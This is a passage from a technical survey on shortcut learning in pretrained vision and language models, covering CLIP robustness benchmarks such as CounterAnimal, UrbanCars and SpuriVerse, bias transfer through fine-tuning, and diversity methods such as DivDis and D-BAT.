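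The two repairs rest on opposite assumptions about where the unwanted behaviour lies. Truncation discards the smallest parts of the update, while GRASP blocks the largest. Each could suit its own data, because a persona present in every example pushes the weights consistently in one direction, whereas a mention of identity in CivilComments is only loosely associated with toxicity and may affect the weights less. If this explanation is correct, truncating the insecure-code model's update would preserve the persona, and applying GRASP to CivilComments could remove part of the task. The form of training may also matter, since Sun and Troitskii found that low-rank adaptation did not match the results of truncating a full update. Neither team tested its method on the other's kind of data, so choosing between them would still require examples that reveal what the model had wrongly learned.

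## Do large pretrained models still rely on shortcuts?

Large pretrained models still rely on shortcuts. Models pretrained on billions of captioned images are less accurate when an object appears in an unusual setting, and some associations learned in pretraining persist after further training on data that lack them. Filtering the pretraining data reduces these drops in accuracy, as does using larger networks in some tests. The extent of the problem is less certain because researchers built two of the best-known tests from the errors of a particular model.

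### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

CLIP can classify images without any training on the downstream task, so its errors cannot come from a shortcut in the downstream data. It has one network that turns an image into features and another that does the same for text. Pretraining makes the features of an image similar to those of its caption. To classify an image x, the user writes a short text t_c for each class c, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and the model picks the class whose text is the closest match:

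prediction = the class c with the largest sim(φ_image(x), φ_text(t_c))

Here φ_image and φ_text are the two networks, and sim is the cosine of the angle between their outputs. This is zero-shot classification, in which the text features act as a linear head without being fitted to labelled examples.

A poor zero-shot result may come from the head rather than the backbone. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) report that zero-shot CLIP averaged 84.2% on Waterbirds but scored 35.2% on the worst group. Zhu and colleagues reached 89.7% with DFR on a CLIP backbone of the same architecture. Most of the zero-shot failure therefore seems to come from the head, where the text features weight the image features, as the background failures of fine-tuned networks mostly did.

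### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for shortcuts that CLIP learns from web data. They argued that the usual robustness tests can't reveal these, because most of those tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They built a new test set, CounterAnimal, in four steps:

1. They downloaded 300 to 800 photos per animal from the nature website iNaturalist, using animal names from ImageNet.
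2. They removed unclear and mislabelled photos and labelled the background of the others by hand.
3. They classified the photos with one zero-shot CLIP model, which had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names.
4. They kept the animals for which this model's accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. Photos with the best background became the easy group, and photos with the worst became the hard group.

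The resulting dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones. The model's accuracy on ice bears (ImageNet's name for polar bears) fell from 97.6% on snow to 70.9% on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees.

The table shows averages over all the animals. The first row is for the model used to choose the photos, and the other rows are for other models. In a name such as ViT-B/32, the letter gives the size of the network (B, L, H or bigG, from smallest to largest), and the number is the width in pixels of each image patch the network processes. DFN-2B and DFN-5B are filtered datasets, while the LAION datasets are only loosely filtered.

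| Model | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, larger images | DFN-5B | 90.2% | 83.7% | 6.6 |
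| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every model did worse on the hard photos. Some of the drop may have nothing to do with shortcuts, because the two groups contain different photos of each animal, and a vulture in a tree may be harder to see than one in the sky. Wang and colleagues checked how often each background occurs by searching the web dataset LAION-5B for the 100 images that best matched each animal's name. They counted 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. The easy background was more common for most animals, as expected if the models rely on shortcuts, but not for all of them. For the arctic fox, they counted 23 on snow and 26 on grass.

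Accuracy fell by fewer percentage points for two models that connect an image encoder to a language model. When choosing among 20 names, MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7% and LLaVA-1.5's from 40.1% to 30.1%. But these models were much less accurate to begin with. They lost 17% and 25% of their initial accuracy, while OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 17%.

### Choosing photos by one model's errors

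Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to the shortcuts in CounterAnimal. That comparison favours the ImageNet models, because the easy and hard groups of photos were chosen using a CLIP model. The gap between the groups reflects that model's chance errors as well as its shortcuts, and models with similar training are likely to share some of both.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by repeating the procedure with an ImageNet ResNet-50 in place of the CLIP model, which produced a set they named CounterAnimal-I. The table gives the drop from easy to hard photos, in points, on both sets.

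| Model | CounterAnimal, chosen by CLIP | CounterAnimal-I, chosen by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The CLIP ViT-B/16 lost twice as much accuracy as the ImageNet ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal, but slightly less on CounterAnimal-I. Together, the two sets show that the two kinds of model have partly different weaknesses. For ostriches, for example, the hard background was water when selected using CLIP and rock when selected using the ResNet-50, while for vultures both methods selected the same pair of backgrounds. Neither set can show which kind of model relies less on backgrounds in general.

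The size of the drop also depended on the text. Wang and colleagues selected the photos using the text "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. When they instead averaged the features of 80 different texts, the drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points for the model used to select the photos, and from 23.5 to 20.1 points for OpenAI's model of the same size.

### Captions and backgrounds

Captions might be expected to help, since they usually name the object and not its surroundings. Wang and colleagues proved that they need not, using a simplified CLIP with linear encoders. Each image has a core feature of average strength 1 with noise σ, and a background feature of strength μ with noise s. The background matches the class in a share p of the training pairs. On images where the background points to the wrong class, the zero-shot error is then at least 1 − Φ(κ), minus a term that vanishes as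 the dataset grows, with

κ = [(1 + σ²) − (2μp − 1)] / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²)

In the numerator, the core feature contributes 1 + σ² and the background contributes 2μp − 1, which is subtracted here because the background disagrees with the correct class. If μ = 2, σ = 1, s = 0.5 and p is very close to 1, then κ = (2 − 3)/2.5 = −0.4, and the error is at least 66%. When the background agrees with the class, the contributions add up to (2 + 3)/2.5 = 2, and accuracy is at least 98%. The theorem requires a strong background feature and an almost perfect correlation, so it describes an extreme case.

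Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned real CLIP models on object images in which 80% of each class shared a background colour. Training with CLIP's own objective made the models no more robust than ordinary full fine-tuning, even when the captions named the colour. These experiments suggest that any advantage CLIP has on shifted data comes from its pretraining data rather than its objective.

### A comparison of 194 models

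CounterAnimal covers a few dozen models and one type of shortcut. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 public vision-language models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and 24 pretraining datasets. The models classified images from ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars zero-shot. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as pickups). The dataset has two shortcuts, because its makers pasted each car onto a city or country background and added a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car type, background and object form eight groups.

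The table shows rank correlations between properties of the models and their accuracy.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the pretraining dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

ImageNet accuracy also correlated only weakly (0.27) with results on UrbanCars. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

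Because the models differ in many ways at once, Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet on average and did better in all but one. On the worst group, it averaged 0.6 points lower for CelebA and 4.2 points lower for UrbanCars. The effect on UrbanCars was more unpredictable than consistently harmful, with 12 gains and 13 losses, some of them above 40 points. Three sizes of one SigLIP2 model, from smallest to largest, scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%.

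Sarridis and colleagues then split the UrbanCars images by how many cues were misleading. The correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the second object both matched the car, and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation between dataset size and accuracy was about the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54). The researchers suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

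Some of the UrbanCars failures may not come from shortcuts. A zero-shot model that calls too many vehicles country cars, whatever the background, will also score badly on at least one group. The choice of text also affects how strongly worst-group accuracy correlates with scale. With the 80 texts normally used for ImageNet, its correlation with parameter count rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and its correlation with dataset size rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

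### Curated pretraining data

On UrbanCars, models pretrained on the filtered dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst group, while models pretrained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. These averages cover different networks, so the 25-point gap also reflects differences in architecture and training, although Sarridis and colleagues attribute it to curation alone.

Models with the same architecture and the same amount of data allow a fairer comparison. Among ViT-B/16 models pretrained on 400 million pairs, worst-group accuracy was 51.2% with OpenAI's data, 66.4% with LAION-400M and 71.2% with MetaCLIP-400M. The order was the same for ViT-B/32 (29.6%, 52.0% and 54.4%). Using the best dataset instead of the worst thus raised accuracy by at least 20 points. However, OpenAI's dataset and MetaCLIP-400M are both curated, and MetaCLIP-400M was designed to resemble OpenAI's. We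 therefore can't infer much from the fact that a dataset is curated unless we also know how it was curated.

CounterAnimal gives more direct evidence that filtering helps. A CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 16.0 points when pretrained on LAION-2B, but only 10.2 when pretrained on DFN-2B and 9.4 when pretrained on DataComp-1B, both of which are filtered datasets.

### Do larger models or larger datasets help more?

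The two studies' findings on scale conflict. On CounterAnimal, larger networks lost less accuracy, but five times as much LAION data reduced the drop by only one or two points. Among the 194 models, larger datasets were associated with better results on UrbanCars, but larger networks were not.

Part of the disagreement about network size comes from the choice of models. Sarridis and colleagues' 26 comparisons cover 11 sets of models. In all five SigLIP sets, the largest model did worse on UrbanCars than the smallest. In the other six, it did better in four, equally well in one and much worse in one. CounterAnimal's results include no SigLIP models. Both studies tested CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B, and the largest of these beat ViT-L/14 on both tests, with a drop of 10.6 points versus 16.0 on CounterAnimal and a worst-group accuracy of 78.4% versus 72.8% on UrbanCars. But ViT-H/14, which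 is between them in size, reached only 48.8% on UrbanCars.

Patch size accounts for another part. Moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal makes the patches smaller but barely changes the size of the network. Smaller patches also helped on UrbanCars, by an average of 6.8 points in comparisons where nothing else changed.

The disagreement about data may come from differences in the dataset sizes tested. The 194 models include some pretrained on very little data. For CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 21.2% with 13 million pairs, 40.7% with 128 million, 62.0% with one billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. LAION models averaged 60.3% with 400 million pairs and 62.2% with two billion. The benefit seems to level off below a billion pairs, but the exact point is uncertain because these averages mix different networks. CounterAnimal's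 main comparison covers only datasets of 400 million pairs or more. More data did help in an additional test that included smaller datasets. A ViT-B/16 lost 21.7 points when pretrained on a 140-million-pair subset of DataComp-1B and 16.1 with the full dataset.

A controlled experiment at a much larger scale fits this reading. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models on 100 billion image-text pairs and on random samples of one billion and ten billion of those pairs, using the same amount of computation for each dataset size. The largest dataset narrowed the differences in accuracy between income levels and between world regions, but had no effect on the models' association of occupations with gender. Evidently, more data from the same source covers rare cases better but does not make common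 associations less common.

### SpuriVerse and multimodal chat models

Models that answer questions about images have many more possible shortcuts than a bird or car classifier. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading cue could explain. For example, a model may see an umbrella and answer that it is raining, even though the sun is visible.

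Yang and colleagues checked each cue by generating ten images with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the cue if at least one of three models was 30 points less accurate on the images that contained it. This left 124 shortcuts, each with its original question and ten synthetic images. The table gives the accuracy of six of the 15 models they tested. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same benchmarks.

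| Model | Original questions | Synthetic images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The original questions exaggerate the problem, especially for GPT-4o, because they are questions it had failed. They are probably harder than ordinary questions for other reasons too. The synthetic images are better evidence because the check compared images with and without the cue. But the selection kept only cues that had misled one of the three models in that check, so the scores do not measure how often models make such mistakes in normal use. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and current ones may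 do better.

Instructions helped somewhat. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 25.0%, and asking it to name possible misleading cues before answering raised it to 41.9%. Fine-tuning helped much more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on the original questions for the remaining shortcuts.

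| Fine-tuning data | Llama 11B, unseen shortcuts | Llama 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen 7B, unseen shortcuts | Qwen 7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with the cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

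Fine-tuning on the synthetic images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on unseen shortcuts but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that they need shortcuts for part of their normal performance. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to reject the obvious answer, because the most prominent cue suggests a wrong answer in every training example. That rule would work on unseen shortcuts of the same kind and fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The smaller drop after mixed training fits both explanations.

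### Language models after post-training

Language models go through further training after pretraining, and the data for it can also contain shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares several methods for this training on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The table shows average accuracy over the three models when 10% or 90% of the training examples contained an artificial pattern.

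| Task and pattern | Supervised, 10% | Supervised, 90% | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, correct solutions contain a certain word | 55.1% | 56.7% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Arithmetic, all results lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% | 64.3% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Questions on a text, correct answers contain a date | 39.9% | 42.3% | 31.1% | 30.2% |
| Questions on a text, answers never come from its beginning | 43.9% | 32.0% | 30.5% | 30.1% |
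| Questions on a text, the correct response is always "no answer" | 46.5% | 10.8% | 30.9% | 28.4% |

Superficial patterns, such as a certain word or a date, did almost no harm. Performance dropped sharply when models were trained to reply "no answer" nearly every time, and larger models were no more robust. With supervised fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2% to 7.0% and the 3-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 12.2%.

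DPO looks more robust in this table, but the training settings differed. Supervised fine-tuning ran for three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO ran for one pass at 0.000003. The DPO models may have kept their accuracy mainly because they changed less, as models trained with low-rank adaptation did in the image experiments by Hwang and colleagues.

The kind of shortcut also determines whether better pretraining helps. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automatic method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model writes short programs that check for surface patterns, such as a negation word, and statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier then gives a lower probability to the label associated with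 the pattern, it was using the pattern.

The method found ten patterns in MultiNLI, of which BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. A pattern can predict the label well without affecting the model. For example, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither model used this pattern.

RoBERTa, which has more pretraining, scored far higher than BERT on HANS, a test set where word overlap is misleading (74.5% against about 52%). On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than BERT's (55.7% against 59.0%). Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pretraining overcomes reliance on word overlap but does not stop models from associating mentions of identity with toxicity. A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches the grammar that HANS requires, but web text often mentions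 certain groups in hostile contexts. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from two small, old classifiers.

Ravuru and Srivastava also looked for patterns in RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers used to test reward models. These models score answers during post-training. Apologetic refusals were strongly associated with the preferred answer on safety questions, while length and formatting were strongly associated with rejected answers in another part of the data. They did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns.

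### Do pretraining biases survive fine-tuning?

Zero-shot tests show what a model learned in pretraining, but many users train the model further on their own data. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested whether further training removes a bias learned in pretraining. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset, and adapted it to other datasets without the squares. Then they measured how often adding the square made the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

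The square still caused errors after adaptation, even when only a small share of the ImageNet pictures had contained it. It caused more errors with a frozen backbone than after full fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues then added squares at random to all classes of the downstream data, so that the square did not predict the class. Full fine-tuning on these data removed the bias, but training a new head on a frozen backbone did not remove it completely.

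They explain the transfer with the property of linear models behind the theorem by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Training does not change the weights in directions that the downstream data never cover. This property lets pretraining help with unfamiliar inputs, but it also lets pretraining bring in unwanted associations that nothing in the downstream data would reveal or correct.

Naturally occurring biases also transferred. Salman and colleagues chose pictures from the MS-COCO dataset so that dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. A network trained on these pictures remained sensitive to people even after all its weights were fine-tuned on pictures without people. They also tested unmodified ImageNet, where a round yellow shape is a strong cue for tennis balls. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, reacted to yellow circles pasted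 onto the test images, but networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

These results show a weakness of last-layer retraining. Fitting a new head to balanced data cannot correct for a cue that never occurs in those data, and it may only partly remove a bias that the data were balanced against. In a test on CelebA, Salman and colleagues pretrained a network on data in which most old faces were men's and most young faces were women's. They then fitted a new head to equal numbers of men and women in both age groups, and it still associated men with old age.

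Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but relatively small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected them, often with a negligible effect on performance. This is consistent with the yellow-square experiment, in which full fine-tuning on suitable data removed the bias. Pretraining can even reduce a bias. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models depended slightly less on where things appear in an image than models trained from scratch.

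### Finding out where a shortcut came from

When a fine-tuned model relies on a shortcut, it is often unclear whether pretraining or the downstream data introduced it. Păduraru and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, developed a method called BEE that finds shortcuts by examining the weights of a linear head. It begins with a head made from CLIP's text features for the class names and trains it on the downstream data. During training, the weights w_k for class k move away from the class name and towards whatever predicts the class. Because text and images share the same features, BEE can compare the trained weights with the text features M(c) of any concept c, such as "firemen". The score of concept c for class k is

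w_k·M(c) − the smallest w_j·M(c) over all classes j

A high score means the concept favours class k much more than some other class. A language model first removes concepts that are part of a class's definition. The method needs no minority examples because it does not use the model's errors.

On ImageNet, BEE linked firefighters to the class "fire truck". To test this link, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firefighters. The CLIP model with the trained head recognised the bird in all the pictures without firefighters, but in only 5.3% of the pictures with firefighters. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firefighters "fire truck", although none of them showed a fire truck.

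The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet also fell from 100% to 30.1% on these pictures, and that of a ViT-L/16 fell to 55.9%. Because neither network used CLIP, Păduraru and colleagues infer that the shortcut comes mainly from ImageNet and not from CLIP's pretraining. The inference is reasonable, but the results for these networks show only that accuracy fell, which could also happen because firefighters make the bird less prominent. CLIP's pretraining could also contribute to the shortcut, since web images probably show firefighters with fire trucks too. Classifying the same pictures with CLIP's original text features would separate the two sources more directly.

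BEE can also supply some of the information that is missing under complete correlation. Păduraru and colleagues removed all minority examples from the training data and added a penalty that keeps every class equally close to the concepts BEE had found. With linear heads on frozen features, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9% on Waterbirds and from 18.6% to 31.3% on CivilComments, but only from 9.6% to 10.4% on CelebA. Group DRO did no better than ordinary training, as expected with no minority groups to reweight. BEE's improvement depends on the language model identifying that "forest", for example, is not part of what makes a bird a landbird. Even so, the new heads stayed far below the roughly 90% that heads fitted to balanced data reach on Waterbirds.

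## Does searching for several different classifiers still help on a pretrained backbone?

Searching for several different classifiers can still help on a pretrained backbone, mainly when the training data contain no minority examples. The training labels are then not enough to identify the right feature, so a method has to find several candidates and use outside information to choose between them. DivDis succeeded this way on a version of Waterbirds where ordinary training failed, but its success depends heavily on the backbone and the unlabelled data. When minority examples are available, diverse classifiers have improved only slightly on last-layer retraining with group labels.

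### Why complete correlation is the hard case

When the bird and background are completely correlated, a classifier can get every training label right by using either one. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* about BAR, a dataset of human actions in typical places. The same pictures and labels could equally be used to train a classifier to recognise places. A better backbone can make one feature easier to use, but it cannot reveal which one the labels refer to.

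*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers methods that compare several training environments, such as different hospitals, and keep the features whose relation to the label is stable. If the shortcut's relation to the label is also stable across those environments, the right features can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data of the same kind.

Methods that give minority examples more weight also have none to reweight when the training set lacks minority groups. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced DivDis and compared it with such methods on three benchmarks after removing the minority groups from the training sets. In their version of CelebA, the task is to recognise a slightly open mouth and the shortcut is lipstick. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

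| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

DivDis had more information than the other methods, because it also used unlabelled images or sentences in which the shortcut sometimes failed, and 16 labels for some of them. It did not always score highest. When the task was to recognise wavy hair and the shortcut was high cheekbones, group DRO reached 83.7% and DivDis reached 67.1%.

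### How DivDis works

DivDis trains one backbone with N heads, usually two. Every head has to fit the labelled training data, and the heads have to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p)

L(fᵢ) is the average loss of head i on the labelled data, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the other two terms. MI is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads:

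MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ_{a,b} pᵢⱼ(a, b) log [ pᵢⱼ(a, b) / (pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b)) ]

Here pᵢ(a) is the share of the unlabelled examples that head i assigns to class a, and pᵢⱼ(a, b) is the share that head i assigns to class a and head j to class b. If the unlabelled images show each kind of bird equally often on land and water, a bird classifier and a background classifier agree on half of them and have zero mutual information, the lowest possible value. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much each head's class shares pᵢ differ from an expected distribution p. Keeping this difference small prevents a head from minimising the second term by putting all the unlabelled images in one class.

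Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every image even though both rely on the same feature.

The next stage is to pick a head. One way is to label the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that gets most of them right. On the stacked digits and photographs, a single label was enough. A random sample also works but needs more labels. If the best head's error rate is lower than the second-best head's by Δ, the number of random labels that identifies the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ is

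m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

With two heads, a difference of 50 percentage points and δ = 0.05, this gives 36 labels. With 20 heads it gives 54, so adding candidates requires few extra labels as long as one of them is clearly better. A person can also choose a head without labels from the new setting, by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head uses.

Labeling the examples on which the heads disagree has an advantage over the usual approach of labeling those on which a single model is uncertain. A model that has learned a shortcut can be confident and wrong on the examples that would expose the shortcut, so the usual approach can miss them. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes this failure, in which labels go to examples that the model is uncertain about but already classifies correctly, and it learns little from them.

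Choosing a head takes far fewer labels than fitting one. On completely correlated Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with four labels did better than DFR with 128, although DivDis had the advantage of also using the unlabelled data. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the head on a larger balanced set and reached 89.9% on completely correlated Waterbirds, compared with 82.4% for DivDis, but they used a different training recipe.

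On the original Waterbirds, which has minority examples, DivDis scored 85.6% on the worst group and Just Train Twice scored 86.7%. On the original CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% and Just Train Twice 81.1%. DivDis did better on both datasets when the researchers chose the settings by average accuracy, without group labels, but its main advantage is on data with complete correlation. For collapsed lungs in CXR-14, it raised the AUC for patients without a chest drain only from 71.7% to 73.7%.

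### How D-BAT works

D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after another. The first, h₁, gets ordinary training. The second, h₂, minimises

(1/n) [ Σ ℓ(h₂(x), y) + α Σ A(x̃) ]

where the first sum runs over the n labelled training examples (x, y), ℓ is the usual loss, the second sum runs over unlabelled examples x̃, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For two classes, the penalty on agreement is

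A(x̃) = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to class 0 for x̃, and so on. The expression in the brackets is the probability that the networks disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give class 1 a probability of 90%, this is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network gives class 1 only 10%, the penalty falls to 0.20.

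Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simple case where colour and shape each determine the label in training, the first network uses only colour, and the unlabelled data contain the combinations of colour and shape missing from training. The second network then has to use only shape.

In experiments on small networks, training a second network to disagree with the first on unlabelled images raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on digits with random colours, and from 50.0% to 73.3% on digits stacked with photographs of cars and trucks. When the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats, accuracy on the stacked images reached only 58.0%. The method can fail if the unlabelled images look too different from the training images, because the second network can then detect which set an image comes from and disagree only on the unlabelled ones, without learning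 a new feature for the task.

D-BAT gives each classifier its own backbone because, as Pagliardini and colleagues argue, no head can use a feature that a fixed pretrained backbone has discarded. The objection is sound in principle, but refitted heads have recovered birds and hair colour well from pretrained backbones, even after training with complete correlation. The objection matters more for tasks such as MultiNLI, where frozen features have performed poorly.

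Neither the DivDis nor the D-BAT paper states whether its image networks started from pretrained weights. Their Waterbirds scores suggest the networks did, since a ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained from scratch on that dataset scored only 53.9% even with a refitted head.

### Penalising aligned gradients

Teney and colleagues look for different classifiers without any unlabelled data. They train many small classifiers gᵢ on the output h of a shared backbone, or directly on the pixels, and minimise

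Σᵢ R(gᵢ) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

R(gᵢ) is the training loss of classifier i, and hₖ is the input to the classifiers for training example k. The gradient ∇gᵢ(hₖ) measures how the classifier's highest class score changes with each entry of hₖ. If two classifiers respond to the same entries in the same way, their gradients point in a similar direction and the product is large. The penalty, with strength λ, therefore pushes the classifiers to rely on different entries.

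The method worked on collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label. Ordinarily trained networks used only the handwritten digit and did no better than guessing when only one of the other images predicted the label. With 96 classifiers, the best one for each of the other images reached 84.7% accuracy on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks trained on collages where only that image predicted the label reached 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%. These classifiers worked on raw pixels, with no pretraining.

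The gains were much smaller on pretrained features. Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers to differ from one another on a frozen ResNet-50 for BAR. The best reached 67.1% accuracy, while the best of 64 independently trained classifiers reached 64.9%. Spectral decoupling, a penalty on large scores that Puli and colleagues also tested, gave 67.0%. The researchers picked the best classifier by its test accuracy, so these figures assume perfect selection. Zhu and colleagues later reported 74.4% on BAR for a CLIP ResNet-50 with no training on the task, so changing the pretraining helped more on this dataset than diversifying the classifiers.

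Pagliardini and colleagues point out that two networks can encode the same information even when their gradients are at right angles. In their tests with two classifiers, the gradient penalty either hardly increased use of the neglected feature or increased it but reduced accuracy. In tests by Lee and colleagues, classifiers trained with the penalty failed to find the harder features in collages when they shared a backbone trained from scratch.

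### How much should two classifiers disagree?

Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis and D-BAT each work best with a particular kind of unlabelled data. They demonstrate this with points in a square whose coordinates x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1, labelled by whether x₁ is positive. All the training points lie in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where x₁ is positive exactly when x₂ is negative, so the sign of x₂ is a perfect shortcut. The first classifier uses this shortcut, and each method then searches for a second one. They used a version of DivDis that, like D-BAT, trains the classifiers one after another.

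Let r be the share of unlabelled points on which the shortcut gives the right label. A correct classifier agrees with the shortcut on exactly that share. D-BAT's penalty is smallest when the second classifier never agrees with the first, while DivDis's is smallest when they agree on half of the points. Each method can therefore find the correct classifier only at its own value of r:

| r | Second classifier from D-BAT | Second classifier from DivDis |
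|---|---|---|
| 0 | correct | diagonal boundary, right on half of the unlabelled points |
| 0.5 | the exact opposite of the shortcut | correct |

The opposite of the shortcut also gets every training label wrong, so the penalty has outweighed the training data. Between the two values, the boundaries rotate gradually from one solution to the other.

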